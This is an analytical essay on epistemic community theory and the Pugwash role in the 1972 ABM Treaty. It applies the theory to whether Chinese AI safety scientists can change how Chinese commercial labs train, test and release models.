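# Epistemic communities, the Pugwash precedent and Chinese AI scientists' influence on commercial AI labs

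## What epistemic communities are and how they are supposed to change policy

Some of China's best-known AI scientists have signed international statements warning that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, but companies build most of the country's most capable models. Whether these scientists can change what the companies do depends on an old question in political science, which is when expert advice changes the decisions of people who hold power. One well-known answer is the theory of epistemic communities, which international relations scholars developed in the early 1990s. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim, and whose knowledge policymakers treat as authoritative. Causal beliefs are beliefs about what produces a problem and which action would change it, for example that missile defences speed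 up an arms race.

Supporters of dialogue between Chinese and Western AI scientists point to the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which have brought together scientists from East and West since 1957. The conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked scientists on both sides of the Cold War to warn of the danger from nuclear weapons. Pugwash is a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between people from rival countries who do not speak for their governments. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits it with influencing several agreements, including the 1972 treaty that limited anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to intercept incoming nuclear missiles. Pugwash also won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But the agreements may have had other causes, and the prize does not prove that Pugwash influenced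 them.

The closest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint statements since October 2023. Participants include Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Gardels sees a split between the scientists who founded the field and the people now scaling it up for their own purposes or profit, and he places his hopes in the scientists' moral weight and inside knowledge. But Zhang's career shows that the split is not clean, and inside knowledge does not guarantee that the companies will listen to a scientist.

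Commercial labs are companies that develop highly capable AI models. In China they include DeepSeek, which was founded by the founder of a hedge fund; Alibaba, the e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models; Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi chatbot; and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University. The outcome to be explained is their lab practice, meaning how they train, test, release and report on their models, as distinct from what they sign or say.

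Two official or semi-official bodies work close to the companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online and generative AI services. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions that started work in February 2025 as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. Chinese AI scientists face a step that Pugwash scientists did not face in the Cold War, because they must still reach a company after persuading an official, whereas the governments that Pugwash scientists persuaded owned the weapons themselves.

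### What makes a group of experts an epistemic community

The standard definition asks for more than a group of experts who agree. Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, requires a network of professionals with recognised competence in some domain and an authoritative claim to the policy-relevant knowledge in it. The members must also share four things:

1. principled beliefs, that is, values that give them a reason to act;
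2. causal beliefs, which come from their analysis of the problem and let them connect possible policies with likely results;
3. notions of validity, the group's own criteria for weighing evidence and accepting it;
4. a common policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at the problem in the conviction that human welfare will gain from it.

Epistemic communities differ from other groups that try to influence policy mainly in their values and causal beliefs. Haas sorted the groups roughly as follows.

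| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared values** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared values** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators and bureaucratic agencies |

Economists as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community, because they share methods but want different things. Keynesian economists could be an epistemic community, since they share a diagnosis of slumps and a programme for ending them. In the international management of whaling, the whale experts formed an epistemic community, while the industry's managers were an economic interest group and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition. Members need not be natural scientists, come from several countries or meet formally. Haas and his colleagues studied mostly small groups.

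Haas also proposed a test to distinguish an epistemic community from an interest group. If evidence undermines their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group carries on. The test is good in principle but hard to apply, because it can only be used once such evidence has emerged. AI scientists who warn of catastrophe are making forecasts about systems that do not yet exist, so few events could refute them in the short run.

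By this definition, a joint statement on AI risk is only a first step toward an epistemic community. It shows that the signatories share a concern and perhaps an aim, but they may still disagree about where the danger comes from or what kind of experiment would count as evidence of it. Careful wording can hide both disagreements.

### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas described the theory's causal logic as simple, with three parts: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. The protection of the ozone layer illustrates all three.

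Governments turn to experts when they are uncertain. In the 1970s, chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying ozone high in the atmosphere. Officials could not estimate the damage, and they could not protect the ozone layer alone because other countries released the same gases. Haas argued that these two conditions, consequences that nobody can fully estimate and dependence on other states' choices, lead governments to seek advice. They need an explanation of a physical or social process, how it affects other processes, and what would probably happen if they acted, rather than raw measurements or guesses about a rival's intentions.

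The experts interpret problems for governments. They can trace causes and effects, show how one problem affects another, help a government work out where its own interest lies, and help to draft a policy. In the ozone case, atmospheric scientists framed the issue for negotiators, gave them a sense of who would win and lose from a ban, and identified specific policies for governments to adopt. Much of the experts' power comes from persuading officials that some options cannot work, which leaves fewer to choose from. A community can agree and persuade a government but still be wrong, and Haas was explicit that his theory concerns the influence of expert advice, not its correctness.

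Institutionalisation makes the community's influence last. Its members take posts in ministries, advisory committees, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their view of the problem becomes the normal one. Officials who have adopted this view then press it on other governments. Without this step, the experts depend on ministers' willingness to consult them.

In the ozone case, Haas reported that atmospheric scientists who worked for a corporation stuck to their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with their employer's immediate economic needs. This shows, as Haas argued, that commercial pressure does not always change experts' judgement, but it leaves open whether the employer then changed its products because of its own scientists.

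Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, extended the sequence across countries and over a longer period. They treated international politics as a kind of evolution, in which ideas arise, spread, are selected or rejected, and sometimes persist. Experts contribute to policy innovation when they come up with a new way to understand a problem and a way to address it. They aid diffusion when they carry the idea abroad, typically through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contact. Selection happens when politicians adopt one proposal over its rivals, a choice that experts can prompt but do not control. Ideas persist mainly through institutions that the experts helped create and that keep working after the debate ends.

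Trade in services shows how much an epistemic community's influence can vary between stages of policymaking. Governments did not at first describe banking or telecommunications as trade. A community of services experts persuaded them to include services in world trade negotiations, but its influence faded once governments had accepted the idea. Anyone looking only at the late negotiations would have seen officials bargaining over details and no experts of any importance. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American community played a key role in developing new ideas about nuclear arms control, including the case against missile defence, and that its understanding then spread to other nations.

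AI dialogues in which Chinese and Western scientists agree on a text belong to the innovation and diffusion stages. They can fully succeed at both without their proposals ever reaching selection. Adler and Haas made the later stages depend on a demanding condition, that states use their power to support the practices the experts propose.

### Power, and two ways to read a crisis

Haas conceded that the extent to which states act on what expert networks want depends strongly on the distribution of power between states, and that domestic structures also limit it. In the limiting case in his collection, the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, agreement among specialists mattered only in areas away from the main political fights. Earlier research he reviewed had found that science advisers in the United States had only a slight and short-lived effect on policy. He also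 noted that politicians tend to settle an issue on political grounds when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts are divided. These limits matter greatly for AI because, like nuclear weapons before it, it is central to a contest between great powers, while experts have had the most influence on technical issues that attract little political conflict.

A crisis might loosen these constraints. Leaders who do not know what is happening struggle to identify their allies or the strategy that will keep them in office, and the usual procedures may stop working. Haas drew on two schools of thought about how leaders respond. Organisation theorists expect them to look for information and defer to people who can give credible technical advice. More politically minded scholars expect them to take only advice that serves their existing ends or widens their coalition. On this second view, officials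 may also cite the experts' data to justify waiting, or let the experts take the blame when a policy goes wrong.

Haas did not rule out either possibility. He thought that even on the cynical reading, leaders might be unsure where their own political interest lies and so might defer to the experts. He also thought that experts whom politicians bring in for show sometimes end up steering the policy, and that an arrangement made in an emergency can outlast the emergency.

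*Epistemic Communities* (Dunlop, 2011) distinguishes communities that form on their own among researchers from ones that decision-makers assemble, sometimes to justify a decision they have already taken. Political leaders had already chosen monetary union as a goal when the Delors Committee, a group of monetary experts, worked out how the European Community could reach it. Experts in this position influence the means of a policy but not its ends. The same division could arise in China, with scientists writing the technical standard for testing a model while the leadership decides separately how fast the country should build such models.

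An official quoting a scientist is therefore weak evidence for either school, since both would expect it. To tell them apart, it would help to know whether the official held the position before hearing the scientist, and whether the advice went against what he wanted. Advice that made him give up something he wanted is much better evidence of deference than advice that helped him get it.

### How to test a claim of influence

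Haas called his proposed method "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the community's members and uses early publications, testimony, speeches, memoirs and interviews to establish what they believed. She then traces what they did and whom they met, compares decision-makers' beliefs and behaviour before and after, and compares countries where such experts were active with countries where they were not. She also has to identify a credible alternative decision that the experts prevented, and check whether something else explains the outcome just as well.

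The aim is to establish counterfactual influence, meaning that the decision would have been different without it. Suppose a Chinese regulator starts to require tests for dangerous capabilities a few months after scientists call for them. This sequence fits the theory, but the regulator could also have been drafting the rule already out of concern for social stability, copied a foreign law, or acted for a large company that wanted a requirement its smaller rivals could not afford. Drafts from before the scientists' appeal would help to decide between these explanations, as would the wording of the rule if it contained a threshold or test that only the scientists had proposed.

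Comparing countries is harder because no one can observe a China in which the scientists stayed silent. But Haas recommended comparing organisations as well as states, so the method can be applied to companies. One could compare labs that have regular contact with safety-minded scientists with labs that have none. However, a company may seek out such scientists because it is already cautious, in which case the contact does not explain its caution. The before-and-after comparison has to guard against this.

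Researchers have done this work less often than the popularity of the theory suggests. Dunlop found 638 articles, chapters and books that cited Haas's introduction, and reported that few of them identify a community by the four shared elements. Most use the term loosely for any group of experts who give advice. She called counterfactual analysis valuable and underused. She also warned against judging experts' influence by whether they bring about coordinated international policy, as in Haas's study of pollution in the Mediterranean, because that case shows the most that experts can achieve. She prefers to measure what decision-makers learned. That standard is fair for research on governments but too generous for commercial labs, where an executive may learn a great deal about a risk and release the model anyway.

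### Cross's revision

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argued that scholars had applied the idea too narrowly, mostly to natural scientists and economists and mostly in single case studies. Her main proposal is that epistemic communities vary in strength, rather than simply existing or not, and that their strength depends on internal cohesion. She measures cohesion by how the group selects and trains its members, how often and how informally they meet, whether they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. She hypothesised that more cohesive groups have more influence on policy.

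Her evidence comes largely from Europe. The generals and admirals on the European Union's Military Committee have similar training and overlapping careers, and told her that they reach consensus easily. They helped to write a long-term vision for European defence that member states then adopted. Senior EU military officials sometimes send a deputy to a meeting when their governments have given them rigid instructions that would break a consensus. These officials work together all the time. Scientists who meet across a geopolitical divide for a few days at a time have far less contact with each other, although long academic careers in the same field may give them some of the same habits.

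Cross also doubted that experts need a crisis to gain influence. In her view, uncertainty is the normal condition of international politics, and a group that wants a voice in a crisis usually has to earn it beforehand. Officials may consult experts more during a crisis without being more likely to follow their advice. She also rejected the assumption that scientific knowledge persuades better than other kinds, arguing that influence depends on whether society recognises the expertise. Following Adler, she uses the example of the American arms controllers. Nobody could test a theory of nuclear war, yet policymakers treated the theory as proven. Warnings about AI systems that nobody has yet built rest on similar reasoning, so the lack of a decisive experiment need not prevent them from influencing policy.

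The change that matters most for commercial labs is in whom experts try to persuade. Haas and his colleagues wrote about experts who persuade governments. Cross pointed out that experts increasingly address other organisations with decision-making power, including companies, and cited research on private governance in which firms and professional bodies set rules across borders. She also repeated that research's warning that firms must choose to follow such rules. A scientist who persuades a company has no regulator to hold it to its decision if it later changes course.

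David Toke and Ronald Krebs argued that people who use the theory of epistemic communities assume experts have easy access to decision-makers. Cross replied that many epistemic communities are inside government and so already have access. That is true of those communities, but it raises another problem, because a government that appoints its experts can choose ones who agree with it. Cross would say that such experts can still act independently, and that the test is whether the group does more than its formal job requires. That test matters more in China, where the state runs the leading universities and academies, than in the European Union.

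Krebs also suspected that experts may reflect their own country's culture and strategic interests, and there is some evidence for this. Dunlop cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union by Mitchell and colleagues, who found that political values and national context affected the scientists' policy preferences despite their shared training. James Sebenius argued that experts win by bargaining and building coalitions, as everyone else in politics does. If he is right, a community's knowledge gives it access to policymaking but its influence then depends on its allies, and a historian who credits the knowledge alone will overestimate its effect.

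### Communities that failed

Failures show more clearly than successes what experts need to influence policy, because they show which condition was missing. Sometimes it was agreement among the experts. For much of the nineteenth century, medical scientists disputed whether a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera. Cross recounts that governments could enact international sanitary guidelines only after the scientists reached a consensus in the 1890s.

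In other cases, the experts agreed among themselves but faced a rival group with its own credentials, so a government could choose between them and did not have to defer to either. In South Africa's AIDS policy, Jeremy Youde identified an epistemic community and what he called a counter-epistemic community, which had a fundamentally different account of the disease and radically different prescriptions. Dunlop found a milder version in disputes over growth hormones for livestock, where European and American communities interpreted the same evidence differently and officials used each interpretation to justify a separate policy.

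Agreement among experts can work against cooperation. Haas mentions that negotiations over international commodity arrangements collapsed after new knowledge led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains. An epistemic community promotes cooperation only if its causal beliefs imply that cooperation is needed.

Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, observed that public health specialists tend to see policy as a straight transfer of knowledge and to blame poor communication when their advice is not adopted. Political scientists look for causes in the policy process instead. AI scientists need clearer statements if poor communication is the problem, but clearer statements will also fail if officials have other advisers or no reason to act.

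Defenders of the theory have two replies to cases of failure. One is that the group was never an epistemic community, since it lacked shared beliefs or a common aim. That may be true, but a researcher who decides it after seeing the result has made the theory impossible to refute, so researchers have to establish the group's membership and beliefs before they look at the outcome. The other reply is that the influence has yet to appear. Cross and Dunlop both stress that influence can be gradual, and Dunlop notes that a community's ideas may guide policy long after its members are no longer involved. This is also plausible, but it can excuse any failure. Anyone making a claim about Chinese AI scientists' influence should therefore specify which decision the scientists were trying to change and by when.

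### Five conditions and how to check them

This literature yields five conditions for judging whether Chinese AI scientists can affect lab practice. Haas did not draw up this list himself, and the conditions have different origins.

Shared beliefs come from Haas's definition, with Cross's point that a group can be more or less cohesive. State access is an expert's ability to put an argument before the officials who decide. Haas thought that training, prestige and reputation would bring this access, but his critics insisted that researchers demonstrate it case by case. Access depends partly on domestic structure, meaning how centralised a state is and how it is linked to society. This structure shapes how outside ideas enter and whether they are carried out.

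An expert group has a technical monopoly when decision-makers cannot get the relevant technical judgement from anyone else. The idea comes from Haas, who treated control over knowledge as a form of power and noted that professional credentials keep rivals out of the debate. Later work on competing communities treated this monopoly as a condition that may not hold. In AI, the most likely competitors are engineers at the commercial labs, who train the models and see results that outside academics do not.

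A policy window, a term from agenda-setting research, is a limited period when policy can change because a problem, an available proposal and political interest coincide. Haas's equivalent was a shock that drives leaders to seek advice. Cross's doubts are a reason to include slower openings too, such as the routine revision of a law or standard.

The idea of carry-through into practice comes mostly from later work. Haas and Adler followed ideas only as far as policy and institutions. Adler has since judged the research programme incomplete because it neglected how knowledge and power relate to practice, according to the summary of his argument in Faculti's *epistemic communities of practice* (2023). For Pugwash, carry-through meant that a government did what it had agreed to, whereas for AI it means that a company changes what it does, either because a regulator demanded it or because the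 company's leaders accepted the scientists' case. The second route bypasses the state, so scientists who fail to gain access to the state could still influence the labs.

| Condition | It holds if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Shared beliefs | The scientists gave the same account of the danger and its remedy in their own papers and speeches, before they signed a common text | They agree on wording only, or their diagnoses follow the interests of their employers or governments |
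| State access | Identifiable scientists put the argument to officials with power over a decision, before those officials took it | Contact came afterwards, was ceremonial, or stopped at officials with no say |
| Technical monopoly | Officials had nowhere else to go for the judgement and relied on the scientists for it | Company engineers or ministry staff could supply it, or officials chose among rival experts |
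| Policy window | Officials were looking for something to do and the scientists had a usable proposal ready | The matter was already settled, nobody in power was interested, or another group's proposal went through |
| Carry-through | A lab changed how it trains, tests, releases or reports on models, outsiders can verify the change, and it would not have happened without the scientists | A rule or pledge appeared and practice stayed the same, or the lab had already planned the change |

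## How the case against missile defence reached Soviet leaders

The Soviet Union's decision to sign the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) is the best-documented case in which Pugwash may have changed a government's policy. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers to argue that people working across borders, including scientists, at times had a crucial influence on Soviet policy. In his account of the ABM decision, American scientists came to believe that missile defences were dangerous and persuaded Soviet scientists, who took the argument to their political leaders, and the leaders then accepted limits. Each step needs its own evidence, because Soviet scientists could have been persuaded without influencing their leaders.

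### Why American strategists turned against missile defence

The American community of strategists and scientists that Adler studied took shape in the 1950s. At the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, Albert Wohlstetter studied how vulnerable bombers and missiles were to a surprise attack. The economist Thomas Schelling used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out how two enemies could both gain from restraint. Physicists and engineers, including Jerome Wiesner, advised the government on what defences could do. Wiesner had directed the staff of a government study of how to protect the American population. He concluded that no defence effort, however large, would prevent enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war if the Soviet Union was ready to match that effort.

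The arms controllers disagreed about a good deal, but Adler described them as several factions with common ground against shared rivals. One rival school thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war, using active defences to protect itself. Another wanted total disarmament rather than a safer standoff. Most senior officers found the arms controllers' theories odd, because the theories seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even aim at Soviet nuclear forces. If Adler is right, an epistemic community can tolerate many internal disputes as long as its members share a diagnosis and a proposal that follows from it.

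Some members of the community were also close to power. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists the participants in a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control around 1960, including Schelling, Wiesner, McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger. Bundy and Kissinger both later served as national security adviser. According to Adler, the American government based its negotiations with the Soviets on the community's ideas. American diplomats could therefore carry the case against missile defence to Moscow themselves, which complicates any claim that it reached Soviet leaders through Pugwash.

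### How a defence can make both sides less safe

The argument against ABMs is that they can harm arms race stability, by giving each side a reason to build more weapons, and crisis stability, by giving each side a reason to fire first when war looks likely. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the logic.

Suppose that countries A and B have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and that each feels safe as long as it could land all 1,000 on the other. If B builds 500 interceptors that can each stop one warhead, only 500 of A's warheads would get through, so A adds 500 more to restore its old position. If A also builds 500 interceptors, B has to add 500 warheads too. Each country then has 1,500 warheads and 500 interceptors, and could still land 1,000 warheads on the other. Together they have paid for 1,000 extra warheads and 1,000 interceptors, and both are as exposed as before.

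In practice A would probably build more than 500, because new missiles take years to make and A's planners do not know how many interceptors B will have by then or how well they will work. If the planners expect B to have 1,000 interceptors, they will want 2,000 warheads. If B then stops at 500, or its interceptors fail, between 1,500 and 2,000 warheads could land on B, compared with 1,000 before it had any defence.

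In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) recounts that the Soviet Union began deploying interceptors around Moscow in 1962–63 and built 64. The United States responded by developing missiles with several warheads each and adding thousands of warheads to overwhelm the Soviet system. This was far more than 64 interceptors could have required, but the Moscow system was not the only reason for the buildup. American planners also had other uses for the warheads, such as covering more targets.

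Missile defences can weaken crisis stability, which depends on neither side gaining much by firing first. Suppose that A and B have 1,000 warheads each and that neither can protect its missile bases. Whichever fires first can destroy 800 of the other's warheads on the ground. Without defences, the surviving 200 would still devastate the attacker, so firing first gains little. With 500 interceptors around its cities, the attacker can hope to stop all 200, and a country that waits risks losing its power to retaliate. Each government knows that the other can reason this way, so even one that wants peace has a motive to fire before the other does.

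The result depends on what the defence protects. Interceptors around missile bases would let more than 200 warheads survive a first strike, which would make attacking first less attractive. The objection was therefore strongest against defending a country's whole territory.

Soviet listeners had more reason to accept the part of the argument about arms races than the part about crisis stability. Any government that pays for weapons can see the cost of an arms race. Crisis stability matters only to people who do not plan to strike first, and in the early 1960s the Soviet military still wanted to be able to do so if it believed that an American attack was coming.

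### From American to Soviet scientists

American scientists put the case to Soviet colleagues in 1964. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), they said that a determined adversary could defeat an ABM system and that deploying one would set off a race between offence and defence. They proposed a treaty to limit ABMs. The Americans had already worked out this position at home, so Pugwash spread the idea but did not produce it.

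The best evidence that anyone changed his mind concerns the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation. In January 1964 he was deeply sceptical of the American argument, but later that year, after several informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who met him before and after those meetings credited them with the change. Accounts of his views vary, and the Americans may have been too ready to believe that they had persuaded him. But at least two important Soviet participants started out as sceptics, so the Americans were probably not talking only to people who already agreed with them.

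Most of the persuading seems to have happened outside the main multinational conferences. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) studied the conferences alongside a smaller Soviet-American study group. Kubbig (1998) called the Pugwash scientists icebreakers of the Cold War and judged the conferences historically significant as a forum for communication, but also found limits to them. The study group met from 1961 to 1975, after Pugwash meetings. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, chaired it. The American physicist Richard Garwin recalled in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that some of the group's meetings took place in the Presidium, the Academy's governing body.

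The study group still owed its existence to Pugwash. When the first conference met in 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear weapons with each other and no personal networks to draw on. The conferences introduced them, and repeated smaller meetings let the Americans make their case again to people who had not accepted it the first time.

Soviet scientists later confirmed that Americans had persuaded their senior colleagues. In 1983, after President Reagan announced a new missile defence programme, a group of Soviet scientists wrote to American scientists to ask whether they had changed their minds about such defences. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* reports that the group recalled American physicists playing key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists that missile defences were futile and would provoke an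 arms race. The group wanted American help against Reagan's programme, so it had some reason to flatter its readers. It also dated the persuasion to the late 1960s, when Jeremy Stone, later director of the Federation of American Scientists, made five trips to Moscow to argue for a treaty. That date suggests that Soviet physicists changed their minds over several years, starting with the meetings of 1964.

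Meeting American scientists probably influenced what most of the Soviet participants believed about ABMs. They could read American journals, and might have come to oppose ABMs without the meetings, as some Soviet citizens did through their own reflection and American writings. But those citizens were unusually independent critics of Soviet policy. Americans also wrote for American readers, and explained why ABMs were bad for the United States. In person, a physicist from Harvard or IBM could explain why ABMs were bad for the Soviet Union to a Soviet scientist who had known him long enough to judge whether he was sincere.

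### From Soviet scientists to the leadership

A small group of politicians made the Soviet decision. The group included the party leader Leonid Brezhnev, the premier Alexei Kosygin and members of a commission on arms control. Soviet Pugwash scientists and some of their superiors in the Academy had personal and institutional ties to these politicians. They could have used these ties to make the case against missile defence, but there is very little evidence that any scientist did.

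In his 1989 article, von Hippel named Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet nuclear fusion programme, as two scientists who helped persuade the Soviet government. His source was a footnote published in 1984 by Raymond Garthoff, a former member of the American delegation to the arms talks. In 2025 von Hippel stated without qualification that the Soviet scientists "convinced their leadership", and cited Evangelista's book. Several authors agree on this point, but they rely on the same few sources.

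Kosygin's statements in 1967 are the strongest evidence against an early effect. In February he told reporters in London that a system which stops missiles saves lives and does not cause an arms race. In June, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the case against ABMs to him in person. Kosygin rejected it, three years after the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation had started to accept it. Kosygin may have believed what he said, or he may have wanted to avoid conceding anything before negotiations. If scientists had already persuaded him, it was not enough to change what he told the Americans.

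Two other events in 1967 suggest that the leadership was at least paying attention. At a Pugwash conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABMs and a Soviet military official argued against it. Open disagreement within a Soviet delegation was unusual, and political leaders noticed it. In December, Soviet government officials attended a meeting of the study group. Evangelista also suggests that a KGB agent who took part in Pugwash could have reported the discussions directly to the top leadership.

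The timing fits Evangelista's account, though being present or receiving a report does not mean being persuaded. On 1 July 1968, about a year after Glassboro, the two governments announced that they intended to negotiate on strategic arms. The Soviet government later used the language of strategic stability to explain why it wanted to limit ABMs, both publicly and in private contacts with the Americans. By then, someone had taught Soviet officials the argument. They may have accepted it, or they may have used it because they knew it would appeal to the American negotiators.

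The most direct Soviet testimony is a draft memorandum dated 24 September 1972, a few months after the treaty, which Evangelista found in Millionshchikov's papers. Addressed to the Academy's Presidium, it reviews the first 15 years of Pugwash. It says that several proposals discussed by participants had later become "subjects of examination at the government level" and had contributed to treaties. Millionshchikov listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals:

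- the partial ban on nuclear tests;
- the Non-Proliferation Treaty;
- the treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed;
- the Biological Weapons Convention;
- the ABM Treaty;
- the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which limited offensive missiles.

A senior Soviet scientist who knew the system well wrote the memorandum for internal use, so it was not propaganda for foreign readers. But he was reporting on work he had helped to lead, to the body that oversaw it. The list also includes most of the major arms control agreements of the previous decade. If Pugwash had really produced all of them, it would have been among the most effective organisations of the Cold War. The memorandum is good evidence that he believed in Pugwash's influence, or wanted his superiors to, but it does not identify any politician who changed his mind.

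Defenders of the Pugwash account can fairly reply that Soviet policymaking was secret, so few records of such conversations would survive even if they had taken place. While still working on his book, Evangelista said that the Soviet archives contained less than one might hope, according to notes published by Russian Peace and Democracy as *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Rubinson (2019) adds in *Pugwash literature review* that the private conferences and complex organisation make research harder still. The lack of records is therefore only weak evidence against the scientists' influence, though it does not support it either.

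### What the Soviet Union gave up

The treaty barred each country from defending its whole territory but allowed it two ABM sites, one around the capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the Soviets were building a site to defend Moscow when they signed, and the Americans were developing one near Grand Forks to defend missile silos. The Soviets did not want a second site to defend missiles, and the US Congress had little interest in paying for one around Washington. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each.

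Both countries could therefore finish what they had already started. The Soviet leaders gave up the option of building a nationwide defence later. How large a concession this was depends on whether they thought such a defence would ever work.

The terms also make it hard to infer what the leaders believed. A government that fully accepted the argument about crisis stability might have preferred to protect its missiles and leave its capital undefended. The Soviet Union may have kept its capital's defences only because they were already under construction, but the choice gives no sign that its leaders had adopted the whole American theory.

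### Would the Soviet Union have signed anyway?

Evangelista considered other explanations for the Soviet decision and found none sufficient without the scientists. Abrams (2001), in a review, praised Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* for comparing the activists' role with such alternatives. Three of these other explanations deserve the most attention, and they are stronger together than separately.

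The most serious rival explanation is that Soviet leaders agreed to limit ABMs because they had stopped expecting them to work. Soviet missile defence projects had run into technical failures, and some internal assessments judged the technology unviable. If the leaders' technical advisers were all pessimistic by the time the talks began, limiting ABMs meant giving up almost nothing, and the leaders did not need a theory about stability to persuade them. Evangelista thinks the leaders were still too optimistic about the technology, in which case something else must have persuaded them to restrict it. The available evidence does not settle what the leaders expected.

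This explanation may still involve Pugwash, because American scientists had argued both that ABMs would fail and that they would be dangerous. Soviet scientists who passed on only the first argument might have contributed to the pessimism. But Soviet weapons engineers could reach the same conclusion from their own tests. In terms of epistemic community theory, the Pugwash scientists probably had no monopoly on technical knowledge of whether ABMs worked. They had a better claim to special knowledge of how the Americans would respond to a Soviet defence.

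A second explanation is that Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control agreement of almost any kind. Evangelista accepts that this was a significant motive. He also lists the rough equality of the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and the fear of nuclear war among the conditions that favoured cooperation. These factors explain why the leaders wanted to negotiate, but not why they would give up a weapon they still thought promising, so the explanation is convincing only if they also had doubts about ABMs.

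The third explanation is that Soviet leaders heard the argument from American officials. On 16 January 1964, William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and argued that both countries could renounce major ABM systems. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes Dobrynin's recollection of the conversation. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was still deeply sceptical that month, so Foster made the proposal to the Soviet government before that scientist had accepted the reasoning behind it.

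Soviet leaders may have needed Pugwash to believe that the Americans were sincere, though they clearly did not need it to learn the American position. A Soviet leader had good reason to suspect an American defence secretary who urged him to abandon a defensive weapon, and Kosygin's response at Glassboro shows how badly an official approach could go. The same argument might have been easier to accept from a Soviet academician. This is plausible, but nobody has found a statement from Brezhnev or Kosygin that confirms it. The formal negotiations, which ran from November 1969 to May 1972, also gave American officials many more chances to repeat the argument.

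Domestic politics in the United States also affected the result. The Johnson administration launched a national ABM system in 1967 under pressure from Richard Nixon, who was accusing it of allowing a missile defence gap. The army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities, and residents objected. Von Hippel argues that Congress started to listen to the scientists who opposed the system only after residents objected, and that Nixon, as president, had to trade it for limits on the Soviet one. A treaty would restrict an American programme that might otherwise have grown, so the Soviets could have wanted one without believing that their own interceptors were destabilising.

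### How strong the evidence is

An evaluation for philanthropists who might fund Track II dialogues divided the case into six claims and graded the evidence for each. It relied mainly on Evangelista's research, so it reassessed his evidence but did not test it independently.

| Claim about Track II dialogue | Evidence from the ABM case |
|---|---|
| Participants come up with new policy ideas | No positive evidence |
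| Participants change their policy preferences | Strong positive evidence |
| They would not have changed them otherwise | Weak positive evidence |
| They relay ideas to governments and change policy | Weak positive evidence |
| Governments share information and participants build relationships | None for information sharing, strong for relationships |
| Participants advance solutions that both sides can accept | Weak positive evidence |

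The claims graded strong are all about what happened among the scientists. Neither government seems to have used Pugwash to reveal its plans for ABMs, and trust between the scientists probably did not lead officials to trust each other more.

The evaluation rates it about equally likely that Soviet leaders already considered ABMs useless, and would have accepted limits anyway, or that they were still optimistic about ABMs, in which case hearing the scientists' concerns would have been crucial. It nevertheless describes the case as a big win for Track II diplomacy. A reader objected that these two judgements do not fit together well. If the leaders were already inclined to limit ABMs, the scientists may have made the decision more likely without being decisive.

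The objection is sound. With an even split, the chance that the scientists were decisive is at most about one half, unless they also caused the leaders' pessimism. Any doubt about whether their argument reached the leaders lowers the figure further. If, for illustration, there was a 70 per cent chance that it reached and influenced them, the overall chance would be 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 per cent. That would still be remarkable for a series of unofficial meetings, but it falls well short of showing that Pugwash produced the ABM Treaty.

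The evaluation's claim became narrower in reply to questions: if Pugwash had any effect, it was to make the Soviet side willing to propose extensive limits on ABMs and enthusiastic about reaching a deal. Without the scientists, ordinary bargaining might still have led the Soviets to accept an American proposal. The narrower claim is easier to defend because it concerns the Soviet negotiating position, which the scientists could plausibly affect, rather than the final treaty, which also depended on Washington.

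Even if the scientists influenced the decision, it may have slowed the arms race less than they had hoped. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a defence against a full-scale attack. The treaty probably did more good by improving relations and making later negotiations easier.

### A case chosen because it succeeded

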